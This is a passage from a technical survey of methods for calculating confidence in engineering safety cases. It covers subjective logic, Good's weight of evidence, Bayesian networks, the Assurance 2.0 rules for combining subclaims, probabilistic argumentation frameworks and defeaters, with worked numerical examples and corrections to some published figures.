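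The "or" makes sense if the interlock alone can prevent an overdose when the software fails. But the top claim covers all causes, and the diagram describes the strategy as an argument over all identified causes, which suggests that both subclaims must be true. With the plain product, belief in the top claim would be 0.57 and disbelief 0.33. The evidence is the same in both calculations, but few people would approve the scanner based on the second. Heimdahl's slides on the method (2015) list weighing evidence, eliciting confidence and sensitivity analysis as work in progress.

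Herd and colleagues set out to cover the whole diagram. They attach an opinion to every goal, item of evidence and assumption, and interpret every arrow as an operation. Where several premises support a claim, the analyst first combines them according to the strategy:

- If the claim needs all of them, the analyst uses binomial multiplication.
- If any one is enough, the analyst uses co-multiplication.
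- If they are repeated evidence for one claim, the analyst fuses them. Cumulative fusion suits independent evidence, averaging fusion suits dependent evidence, and a weighted version takes account of differences in confidence.

The combined opinion then passes to the parent claim through conditional deduction. This operation needs two further opinions: how credible is the parent claim if the premises hold, and how credible is it if they do not? Where the opinion on the premises has no uncertainty, the calculation is an ordinary weighted average:

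*b*(claim) = *b*(premises) × *b*(claim if they hold) + *d*(premises) × *b*(claim if they do not)

The general formula must also distribute the premises' uncertainty. The pair of conditional opinions serves as the warrant. Like the two factors in the Toulouse model, the pair can give different results for true and false premises.

In Herd and colleagues' worked example, the top goal G1 needs both G2 and G3, which concern separate hazards. G4 and G5 are two independent lines of support for G2, but G5 has no evidence yet. G6 and G7 are alternative safeguards for G3. For every link, they use (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premises hold and (0, 1, 0) if they do not.

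| Goal | Support | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | Evidence of (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| G6 | Evidence of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| G7 | Evidence of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| G2 | G4 fused with G5 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| G3 | G6 or G7 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| G1 | G2 and G3 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

With these link opinions, each deduction multiplies belief by 0.95 and leaves disbelief unchanged. Even if all three items of evidence are perfect, belief in the top goal is only 0.86, because the path from the evidence to the top has three links. With ten such links, it would be 0.60. Adding an intermediate goal to make the argument clearer therefore lowers belief in the top goal, unless the assessor rates the shorter steps as more certain than the long step they replace.

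The base rates raise belief in G1 to 0.74, compared with 0.95 × 0.82 × 0.85 = 0.66 from plain products. If G2 had no evidence, binomial multiplication with base rates of 0.5 would still give G1 a belief of about 0.27. The empty G5 does not lower belief in G2, because G4 supports G2 without it and fusion with an empty opinion changes nothing.

The choice of (0, 1, 0) for failed premises deserves more attention than it gets in the example. Herd and colleagues call it conservative, and it is reasonable where a claim cannot be true without its subclaims. But on a link from evidence to a claim, it turns doubt about a test report into evidence that the system is faulty. The 0.30 against G7 comes entirely from this choice. If a failed test campaign left the question open instead, the disbelief in G7 would be zero and most of that 0.30 would be uncommitted. An assessor deciding between more testing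 and a redesign would want to know whether the 0.30 is disbelief or uncertainty.

Assumptions fit into the same scheme. If G1 depends on an assumption A1, the analyst can keep the result conditional, as "G1, given A1", and carry the condition upwards. Alternatively, the analyst can deduce an unconditional opinion on G1 from the opinion on A1, using one opinion on G1 if A1 holds and another if it does not. The analyst then marks A1 as used, so that doubt about it does not reduce confidence again higher up. When Herd and colleagues weakened their confidence in the assumption, belief in the top goal fell and its Beta distribution widened.

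The links can go in more than one place. As Herd and colleagues describe it, Yuan and colleagues' earlier scheme for subjective logic applies deduction both before and after multiplying the premises. Herd and colleagues apply it once, after multiplication. With two certain premises and a belief of 0.95 for each link, their scheme gives 0.95 and the earlier one gives about 0.89. An assessor therefore cannot reuse link ratings from one scheme in the other.

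The scheme also needs many inputs. This small argument has six deductions, which require twelve conditional opinions in addition to the opinions on the evidence and the assumption. Herd and colleagues filled all twelve with two standard values. For a real case, they suggest counting favourable and unfavourable instances where data exist, and otherwise converting experts' verbal ratings of likelihood and confidence into opinions. They acknowledge that the number of conditionals grows with the argument and that assessors will need a structured way to obtain them.

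Multiplication, co-multiplication and cumulative fusion also require independent evidence. Herd and colleagues note that evidence is often not independent in practice, for instance when several metrics rely on the same dataset or AI model. In a large argument, the shared source may be several levels below the claims it affects. Suppose there are two alternative safeguards, the belief that each works is 0.9, and all the evidence for both comes from one test bench. Co-multiplication gives a belief of 0.99 that at least one works. If a fault in the bench would invalidate both sets of results, the evidence supports a belief of only 0.9.

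## How do probabilistic methods calculate the strength of a safety argument?

Ordinary probability gives each claim one number, the assessor's probability that the claim is true, and treats the remaining probability as doubt, whereas belief functions and subjective logic use at least three numbers. The assessor still has to decide how far each piece of evidence should move that probability, and what to assume when several pieces depend on one another.

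### The weight of evidence

Suppose a working emergency stop would pass a certain test campaign with probability 0.99, and a faulty one with probability 0.11. A pass is then nine times as likely if the stop works. This figure is the likelihood ratio,

P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*),

where *C* is the claim, *E* is the evidence and the vertical bar means "given". If the ratio is 1, the evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false, so it gives no support.

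To get from the ratio to a probability, the assessor needs a starting point. Bayes' theorem is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The evidence is equally strong for two assessors who begin with different odds on the emergency stop, because it multiplies both odds by 9. One assessor begins with even odds and ends with odds of 9, a probability of 0.9. The other begins at a probability of 0.9 and ends with odds of 81, a probability of 0.988.

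Alan Turing used this ratio for codebreaking in 1941, and his colleague I. J. Good spent decades promoting its logarithm as the measure of the weight of evidence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The test campaign has a weight of log₁₀ 9 = 0.95, or 9.5 decibans, a unit Turing named. One deciban is a ratio of about 5/4, which Good thought was about the smallest difference people can judge.

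Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* states that weights of evidence can be added only if the items of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Two test campaigns that use the same faulty instrument are not independent when the claim is false, because an instrument that hides a fault once will probably hide it again.

A high probability for a claim does not mean that the evidence is strong. Suppose a manufacturer's earlier stops have such a good record that the assessor gives the claim a probability of 0.99 before testing. If the assessor then runs a test that every stop passes, whether it works or not, the probability stays at 0.99 because the test adds no evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, therefore use both a measure of evidential strength, such as Good's, and the resulting probability, P(*C*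 | *E*). The measure helps them decide whether the evidence is good enough to accept, and the probability goes into the calculations higher up the argument.

Experts can supply the inputs in words, such as "neutral" for 0.5 and "confident" for 0.9. For an expert who moves from neutral to confident, Good's measure is 0.95. John Maynard Keynes's alternative, log₁₀ [P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*)], is 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm", but it is close to 0.30, the maximum on Keynes's measure for anyone who starts at 0.5. A threshold that suits one measure may therefore be far too strict for another.

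The evidence also has to bear on the right claim. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about what someone measured, such as "the tests reached the specified coverage", from a claim about what the measurement means, such as "the software contains no unreachable code". Their example is American bombers in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the engines needed it instead, because planes with badly damaged engines had not returned and so were not counted.

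A second piece of evidence, *E*₂, helps most when it would be surprising without the claim. If the assessor already has *E*₁, then

P(*C* | *E*₁, *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C*, *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

After a long series of successful tests, another success is expected, so the denominator is close to 1 and the probability barely rises. A clean result from a different technique may raise it more. Static analysis, for example, examines the code without running it and might well have found a problem that the tests missed.

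Evidence that supports a claim under Good's measure may not support what that claim implies, so the measure does not carry up through an argument as a probability does. In Rushby's example, learning that a playing card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, which is certainly red, but gives no support to the claim that the card is red. "Ace of hearts" combines two claims and the evidence addresses only one, so Rushby wants evidence for every part of a claim before anyone uses it to support another.

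### Probabilities inside a claim

When a claim includes a failure probability, engineers calculate it with reliability theory and cite the theory in the argument like any other reasoning. The assessor's confidence in the claim is separate, and Bloomfield and Rushby call it external confidence. A claim with no probability in it, such as "the program meets its specification", has only external confidence.

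The two numbers come together in an estimate of the overall risk:

risk = *p* × (risk if the claim is true) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it is false),

where *p* is the confidence in the claim. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 10 million demands, and knows nothing about what happens if that claim is wrong. The cautious assumption is then that it fails every time, and the risk comes to about 1 in 100. The impressive figure in the claim has almost no effect on the result.

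This is why Strigini (2025) values backup claims. If the figure of 1 in 10 million is wrong, other facts in the safety case might still support 1 in 10,000. If the assessor is certain of that weaker claim, the risk drops to about 1 in 900,000. A safety case that argues only for its strongest claim omits the material needed for this calculation.

Confidence also makes very strong reliability claims possible. A critical failure in an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take roughly 115,000 years. Without other information, after *n* hours free of failure there is only about an even chance of another *n*. But if other evidence already makes the assessor 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, then after the same *n* hours it is likely to run another 10*n* without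 a critical failure.

### Two lines of evidence in a Bayesian network

Safety cases often support one claim in two ways, in the hope that a mistake in one won't affect the other. Whether this works depends on what the two have in common. A Bayesian network represents such connections as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. Each variable has a table that lists how probable its values are for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A computer can use these tables to calculate how probable each value of any variable is, given what the assessor has observed.

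*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a small network for a safety system that should fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One "leg" of the argument is 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is a mathematical verification that the program meets its specification. The tests rely on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct, and the verification relies on the specification. Since engineers usually derive the oracle from the specification, an error in the specification can weaken both legs.

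Let *s* be the unknown probability of failure on demand, *Z* the state of the specification and *O* the state of the oracle, each either correct or incorrect. The joint probability of a value *s* and success in both legs is

Σ P(*Z*) P(*s* | *Z*) P(verified | *s*, *Z*) P(*O* | *Z*) P(no failures | *s*, *O*),

summed over the four combinations of *Z* and *O*. With a correct oracle, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Littlewood and Wright assume that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure and that every program passes verification against an incorrect specification. Dividing by the total probability of success in both legs gives the expert's new belief about *s*.

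In the most favourable example, each leg of the argument alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. That is a large improvement, but if the two doubts were independent, multiplying them would give 0.014.

Even 0.045 is probably too low. The paper describes correctness of the specification and of the oracle as positively associated in this example, but its printed probabilities imply the opposite. The oracle is correct in 38% of cases when the specification is correct, and in 71% when it is not. Reversing the association while keeping the overall probability of each the same gives single-leg doubts of 0.12 and 0.13 and a combined doubt of 0.09. Another of the paper's examples does have a positive association. Its doubt is 0.12 from verification alone, 0.074 from testing alone and 0.062 from both, so verification adds little to the tests.

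A second leg can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright found a set of beliefs with these results:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.800 |
| Successful verification | 0.966 |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.967 |

The likelihood ratio explains this. In the example, the expert thinks that fewer than 1 in 100 programs would pass verification against a correct specification, while the model assumes that all of them pass against an incorrect one. Before any testing, a pass is therefore about 118 times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is correct. After the tests, the verification raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification usually comes with a bad oracle, so the tests also lose much of their value.

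Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold such extreme beliefs, and the assumption that every program passes against a bad specification makes the effect stronger. They found the effect by solving the model algebraically and searching through its parameters. Someone who entered one set of numbers into a software tool would have seen a single plausible answer, with no sign that it depended on an odd combination of beliefs.

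### A network for a test campaign

Bloomfield and Rushby adapted part of this network to study software testing. In their version, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The system has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 50% chance if it is not. An extra variable records whether reviewers judge the specification easy to test, which they do for 95% of correct specifications and 20% of incorrect ones.

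The quality of the oracle depends on both. It is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct and easy to test, 70% if it is correct but hard to test, and at most 2% if the specification is wrong. The system's probability of passing the tests is:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

In the published results, a correct system passes with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%. A pass raises the probability that the system is correct from 98.5% before any tests to 99.49%. The pass is weak evidence, because its likelihood ratio is only about 3, or less than 5 decibans.

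Now suppose that testing goes ahead only if reviewers judge the specification easy to test. This makes a bad oracle less likely, so the share of incorrect systems that pass falls from 33.07% to 13.33% without any added tests, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5. A system that passes is then correct with probability 99.85%.

However, the figures for incorrect systems don't follow from the table. The table gives an incorrect system a 30% chance of passing under a bad oracle, which yields 13.7% without the requirement and 7.6% with it. To get the published figures, that chance would have to be about 86%. The review still helps, but the reduction is 6 percentage points instead of the published 20.

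Bloomfield and Rushby say their probabilities were "plucked from the air". They see more value in changing the inputs to find out which ones matter. The original argument had assumed the oracle was correct, and this exercise correctly identified it as important. The network needs 13 probabilities for five variables, and it can't be generated automatically from the safety argument because the argument doesn't record which subclaims depend on one another.

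### Assurance 2.0 and its earlier rules

Because each network takes this much work, Bloomfield and Rushby reserve them for steps with complicated dependencies. For other steps, they use short formulas from Assurance 2.0, their wider approach to building and judging safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) limits arguments to five kinds of building block, to reduce the "bewildering choice" that writers otherwise face. For instance, one block divides a claim into subclaims, and another connects evidence to a claim.

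Most safety arguments are inductive, but in Assurance 2.0 the subclaims should logically guarantee the parent claim. A sideclaim makes this possible by stating the conditions under which the step is valid. For example, if an argument goes through the hazards one by one, the sideclaim is that the list is complete and covers combinations of hazards. The premises can still be wrong, so the conclusion remains uncertain.

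Assessors first check the logic and look for reasons to doubt the argument. They calculate confidence only if the argument survives these checks. This order is central to Bloomfield and Rushby's case against belief functions and to their reply to critics of numerical confidence. Assessors can then use the numbers to compare arguments or decide where cheaper evidence would do. DO-178C, the aviation software guideline, already reflects decisions of this kind. According to Rushby, it sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for level D, where failures matter much less. A calculation might show how much confidence the objectives omitted at level D would have added.

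Their earlier method had two rules. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the confidences in the subclaims and each doubt *d* is 1 − *c*, then the product rule gives

confidence in the parent = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ,

and the sum-of-doubts rule gives

doubt about the parent = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ, up to a maximum of 1.

The product is the probability that all the subclaims are true if they are independent. The sum of doubts is a worst case that holds however the subclaims depend on one another. The corresponding confidence is the Fréchet lower bound on the probability that all the subclaims are true. For two subclaims, this is *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative.

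Both rules are correct for a list of claims that must all hold, but they work badly for a whole safety case. With ten items of evidence at 0.99 each, both give about 0.9 for the top claim. With a hundred, the product rule gives 0.37 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0. Only the items at the bottom affect the result, so rearranging the argument above them doesn't change it. Deleting a whole branch and its evidence raises the calculated confidence, because fewer items contribute doubt.

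Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged these problems in 2024 and advised using the results only for comparison, a limitation that Barrett and colleagues also point out. But a comparison is not much use if the argument with less evidence scores higher. Neither rule is the default any longer in the method published in December 2025 and revised in Bloomfield and Rushby's version of March 2026.

### Four ways to support a parent claim

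The old rules treat every set of subclaims as a list of requirements, even when the subclaims are different ways of checking the same thing and should strengthen each other.

The new method therefore treats doubt as a collection of concerns. A concern is a scenario in which the parent claim is false, and each scenario has a probability. Each subclaim eliminates some of them. For two subclaims *A* and *B*,

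confidence in the parent = *c*(*A*) + *c*(*B*) − overlap,

where the overlap is the part that both subclaims cover. The assessor seldom knows the overlap and has to estimate it from the way the subclaims relate to each other. Bloomfield and Rushby apply their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Relation between the subclaims | Formula for the parent | Result |
|---|---|---|
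| Diverse: independent support for one claim | 1 − *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ | 0.997 |
| Contained: one covers all that the others cover | largest of *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ | 0.900 |
| Partitioned: each covers its own part | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ | 0.865 |
| Cumulative: each builds on those before it | *c*₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | 0.761 |
| Earlier product rule | *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ | 0.612 |
| Earlier sum of doubts | 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃) | 0.550 |

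The partitioned case has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the cumulative case has conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95. The choice of relation alone changes the doubt from 0.3% to 45%.

For a step with a sideclaim, the assessor multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim. There can also be a factor *k* for the strength of the inference itself:

confidence in the parent = *k* × (result from the subclaims) × *c*(sideclaim)

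With a single subclaim at 0.8, an inference at 0.95 and a sideclaim at 0.9, the parent gets 0.684.

#### Diverse subclaims

Suppose testing makes an assessor 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis makes the assessor 90% confident of the same thing. If the two methods fail independently, the doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%. The sideclaim is that the methods are different enough and independent. If confidence in the sideclaim is 90%, confidence in the parent claim is 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.5%.

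Multiplying 0.995 by 0.9 gives about 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak, but in their calculation it lowers confidence. Multiplying by 0.9 assumes that nothing supports the parent claim if the sideclaim is false. But the test results are still evidence even if the two methods share a weakness. Allowing 95% in that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. Multiplication is reasonable when the whole step fails without the sideclaim, for example when the sideclaim is that the testers measured coverage on the code that will actually run.

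Independence matters most when the subclaims are weak. Two subclaims at 49% give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they eliminate the same concerns, to 98%, if they eliminate completely different ones.

#### Contained subclaims

If *A* already covers everything that *B* covers, then *B* adds nothing and the confidence in the parent claim equals the confidence in *A*. Bloomfield and Rushby see no reason to design an argument this way. But when either subclaim is enough to eliminate a concern, the larger of the two confidences is also the lowest possible value for the combination, whatever the overlap. An assessor who can't justify independence can use this value, called the Fréchet lower bound. For testing and static analysis, it is 95%.

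#### Partitioned subclaims

Other arguments divide the concerns into separate parts. In an argument about two hazards, the parts might be hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both at once. Bloomfield and Rushby give these parts 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted sum is 90.5%, and multiplying it by 99% confidence in the sideclaim lowers it to 89.6%.

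This sum follows the law of total probability and is correct when exactly one of several situations will occur. It would suit a claim about the next flight, which might take place in clear weather, rain or snow. If the parent claim is that a design contains none of three independent flaws, the correct figure is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684. In that case, the weighted sum has the same weakness as the averaging used by Ayoub and colleagues. The logical check does not determine which calculation is right.

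#### Cumulative subclaims

Some subclaims describe steps that must succeed in sequence. For example, a light curtain has to detect a hand, then the controller has to cut the power, and then the brake has to hold. The assessor multiplies the probability that the first step succeeds by the probability that each later step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. Barrett and colleagues' argument for withdrawing a misused AI model has this form.

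If the experts' figures for the later steps already take the earlier steps into account, the product rule still applies, but the steps no longer have to be independent. The wording of the question to the experts therefore matters. They may give different answers to "How likely is the brake to hold?" and "How likely is the brake to hold once the power is off?", and the formula uses only the answer to the second.

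#### Dependence between branches

When the overlap is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several assumptions about it and investigating further if the results differ much. This works within a single step of the argument, but Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna point out in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2026) that a tree-shaped argument does not show how one factor can undermine several branches. The assessor has to trace any shared source, such as a common oracle, and treat the affected branches together, if necessary in a Bayesian network.

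### The emergency stop again

To use these formulas on the emergency stop, the assessor must turn each set of three masses into one probability. Splitting the uncommitted belief equally between the claim and its negation, as subjective logic does with a base rate of 0.5, gives 0.9 for the test campaign and 0.75 for the design review.

If the tests and the review are independent, the doubt is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and confidence is 0.975. If the assessor can't say how they overlap, the Fréchet lower bound on confidence is 0.9, the figure for the tests alone, which leaves a doubt of up to 0.1, four times as much as under independence.

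Bayes' theorem gives a third answer. For an assessor who starts with even odds, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75 correspond to likelihood ratios of 9 and 3. If the evidence meets Good's condition for independence, the final odds are 27 to 1, a probability of 0.964. This is lower than the 0.975 obtained by multiplying the doubts, because that method uses only the chance that both reports are misleading, while Bayes' theorem compares it with the chance that both are right.

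The difference is more serious for weak evidence. If the design review had been lost, all its belief would be uncommitted. An equal split would give it a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the doubts would raise confidence from 0.9 to 0.95, so the lost review would appear to halve the doubt. Bayes' theorem would give the lost review a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave confidence at 0.9.

The error comes from treating a probability of 0.5 as if the review had eliminated half of the concerns, when it had eliminated none. Bloomfield and Rushby's procedure would normally prevent this by excluding evidence with no weight before the calculation, but the same problem affects any weak evidence that is included. One remedy is to use only the belief in favour of the claim, 0.8 for the tests and 0.6 for the review, as the share of concerns eliminated. The formula for independent subclaims then gives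 0.92, and a missing review adds nothing.

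## How does each approach handle reasons against a claim?

The last calculation for the emergency stop used only the belief in favour of the claim, so it left out the reviewers' worry about the relay. Safety engineers call such a worry a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* links defeaters to the "rebuttals" in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which are exceptional conditions that invalidate an argument.

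*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of reasons against a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the machine failed to stop. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, if the test instruments were faulty, the results can't support the claim that the machine stops, but the claim may still be true.

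### Graphs of attacking arguments

Researchers in artificial intelligence study conflicting arguments with argumentation frameworks, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments with arrows showing which argument attacks which. Dung ignored the content of the arguments and asked only which of them a reasonable person could accept together. Consider three arguments:

- **A:** The system passed its tests, so it is safe.
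- **B:** The test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct, is faulty. (B attacks A.)
- **C:** Someone checked the oracle independently. (C attacks B.)

A set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack one another and together attack every argument that attacks any of them. The set of A and C is admissible, but A alone is not, because B attacks A and A does not attack B.

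Dung defined several standards for accepting arguments. Grounded semantics, the most cautious, accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats these steps without the rejected arguments until nothing changes. If B attacks A and C attacks B, it accepts C, rejects B and then accepts A. Without C, it would accept B and reject A. When two expert reports attack each other, it accepts neither. Preferred semantics is more permissive and treats each of the largest admissible sets as a possible position, which here gives one position for each expert. Grounded semantics seems better for a safety decision because someone then has to settle the disagreement.

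### The probability that an argument belongs in the graph

Suppose an assessor gives A a probability of 0.9, B 0.3 and C 0.6. In the constellations approach, which Li, Oren and Norman proposed in 2011 and Hunter developed in 2013, these are the probabilities that each argument belongs in the graph at all. If the three are independent, the possible graphs have these probabilities:

| Arguments present | Probability | Is A acceptable? |
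|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162 | Yes, because C answers B |
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 | No |
| Any graph without A | 0.100 | No |

The three favourable cases add up to 0.792. The same figure can be calculated more quickly as 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4), since A fails only if it is absent or if B is present without C. The remaining 0.208 is the probability that this argument gives no reason to think the system safe, not the probability that the system is unsafe.

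Attacks can have probabilities too. If a faulty oracle would have had only a 50% chance of affecting these tests, the attack from B on A has probability 0.5, and the result rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.846.

The number of possible graphs doubles with every uncertain argument, so 20 arguments give more than a million. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) develops algorithms for this problem. Its general definition allows any probability distribution over the graphs. Assuming independence is a special case that needs far fewer inputs.

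Independence matters a great deal even in this small example. If nobody knows how the three arguments depend on one another, the probability that A is acceptable could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. It is 0.6 if B is present only when A is present and C is missing, for instance because a rushed project both produces bad oracles and skips the checks. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) describes a variant that does not assume independence. This variant adds a special argument representing evidence and attaches the probabilities to links of support between arguments.

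### The probability that someone believes an argument

Thimm introduced a different approach in 2012 and later developed it with Hunter. In this epistemic approach, as *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) explains, the graph is fixed and the uncertainty concerns how far someone believes each argument. The assessor supplies these beliefs and checks them against constraints. Four of the constraints give different verdicts on the same numbers:

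| Constraint | What it requires | A = 0.9, B = 0.3, C = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | If belief in an attacker is above 0.5, belief in its target is at most 0.5 | Satisfied |
| Coherent | Beliefs in an attacker and its target add up to at most 1 | Violated, since 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 |
| Semi-optimistic | Belief in an attacked argument is at least 1 minus the total belief in its attackers | Violated, since B should be at least 0.4 |
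| Founded | Belief in an unattacked argument is 1 | Violated, since C is 0.6 |

An assessor who keeps B at 0.3 must lower A to 0.7 or less to be coherent. If the assessor keeps C at 0.6 and accepts both the coherent and the semi-optimistic constraints, B must be exactly 0.4 and A exactly 0.6. Adding the founded constraint would force C to 1, B to 0 and A to 1. The assessor would then have no doubt about the tests because nobody had thought of an objection to C, which is a poor reason for certainty in a safety case.

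In the constellations approach, 0.9 is the probability assigned to A before anyone considers the attacks, whereas in the epistemic approach it is the assessor's belief in A after considering everything. Under the constellations approach, A is acceptable with probability 0.792 and B with probability 0.12. Results there are always coherent because an admissible set never contains both an argument and its attacker.

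Coherence also applies to the argument, not its conclusion, so an assessor can reasonably be 90% sure that the system is safe and 30% sure that the oracle is faulty, if some of their confidence in its safety comes from elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have published a use of a probabilistic argumentation framework in a real safety case. Of the 12 methods for quantifying confidence in Graydon and Holloway's review, Bloomfield and Rushby count six that use evidential reasoning, five that use Bayesian networks and one that uses weighted averages. The review is about ten years old and covers published proposals, so it can't rule out later or unpublished work.

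### Defeaters as disbelief or lost support

With belief functions, a rebutting defeater adds mass against the claim, while an undercutting defeater moves support to the uncommitted part, as discounting does. Suppose the tests give the claim a mass of 0.9 and leave 0.1 uncommitted. The probability that the oracle is faulty and nobody checked it is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Discounting by this amount reduces the claim's mass to 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792 and raises the uncommitted mass to 0.208, with no mass against the claim. The constellations approach gives the same support, but the masses also show that the rest is ignorance.

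Diemert and Weber point out that few numerical methods represent defeaters separately. In the other methods, the assessor has to allow for each doubt when choosing the masses, and a reader can't later see which doubt caused which reduction.

*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) gives each defeater its own opinion, which challenges the opinion on its target. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the two operators for this, the refuting challenger. It turns belief in the target into disbelief, in proportion to the belief in the defeater, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The other operator is the skeptical challenger, whose name suggests that it shifts belief towards uncertainty.

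Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply the refuting challenger to a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In its tests, the system found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. If it then misses at least half of the cones in two out of ten video frames, adding these ten observations to the test record would lower the belief only to 0.955. The challenge also turns a sixth of the belief into disbelief, so the belief falls to about 0.80. They deliberately depart from Bayesian updating because they want a violation to have an immediate effect.

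The refuting challenger suits a rebutting defeater such as these missed cones, but using it for the faulty oracle would treat doubt about the tests as evidence that the system is unsafe.

### Rules for including defeaters

Diemert and three colleagues published 12 rules in 2024 for including defeaters in a confidence calculation. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, reduces them to 11 because one was redundant. The main ones are:

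- Adding a credible defeater must lower belief in the claim.
- Resolving a defeater must never lower belief in the claim.
- Belief in the claim can reach its maximum only if every defeater has been resolved.
- Stronger belief in a defeater must never raise belief in the claim.
- The assessor must be able to say how important a defeater is separately from how credible it is.

Dempster's rule can break the requirement about maximum belief, because if one source gives the claim full belief, the combined belief stays full despite any less-than-certain evidence against the claim.

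Diemert tested the rules by extending a Bayesian-network method from Hobbs and Lloyd. If a defeater with weight *w* is true, it multiplies belief in the claim by 1 − *w*. Another parameter, the leakage, can represent how far an assessor would reject an unanswered doubt. With a leakage of 0.7 for the faulty oracle, the doubt's credibility is 0.3 without the check and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 with it. If the defeater's weight is 1, belief in the claim with the check is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.792, as before.

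Diemert warns that these parameters are difficult to apply, and his own example shows why. In an example about a car's adaptive cruise control, he uses a failure analysis to counter the doubt that a hardware interlock might fail. He sets the leakage to 0.5 to show that the analysis alone is not enough to reject the doubt, but in his formula a perfect analysis rejects it completely. The 0.5 instead limits the doubt's credibility to at most 0.5, even if the analysis is worthless.

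### Does answering a doubt count as support?

Suppose someone raises a doubt and the developers show that it is unfounded. Diemert describes three ways to treat the claim afterwards:

- In the **eliminative** interpretation, answering the doubt is itself support for the claim.
- In the **deductive** interpretation, it only restores what the doubt took away. A claim with no other support remains uncertain.
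- In the **strict** interpretation, any unresolved defeater defeats the claim completely, however weak the defeater is.

How a method handles reasons against a claim can decide the result. On Diemert's scale, 0 means that a claim is false, 1 that it is true, and 0.5 that the assessor is completely uncertain. He calls his extended network deductive, but in the cruise-control example it assigns 0.8 to two claims that have no support, only a defeater with a credibility of 0.2. Under his definition, neither claim should exceed 0.5. Applying that limit would lower belief in the top claim from 0.67 to about 0.53, barely above complete uncertainty.

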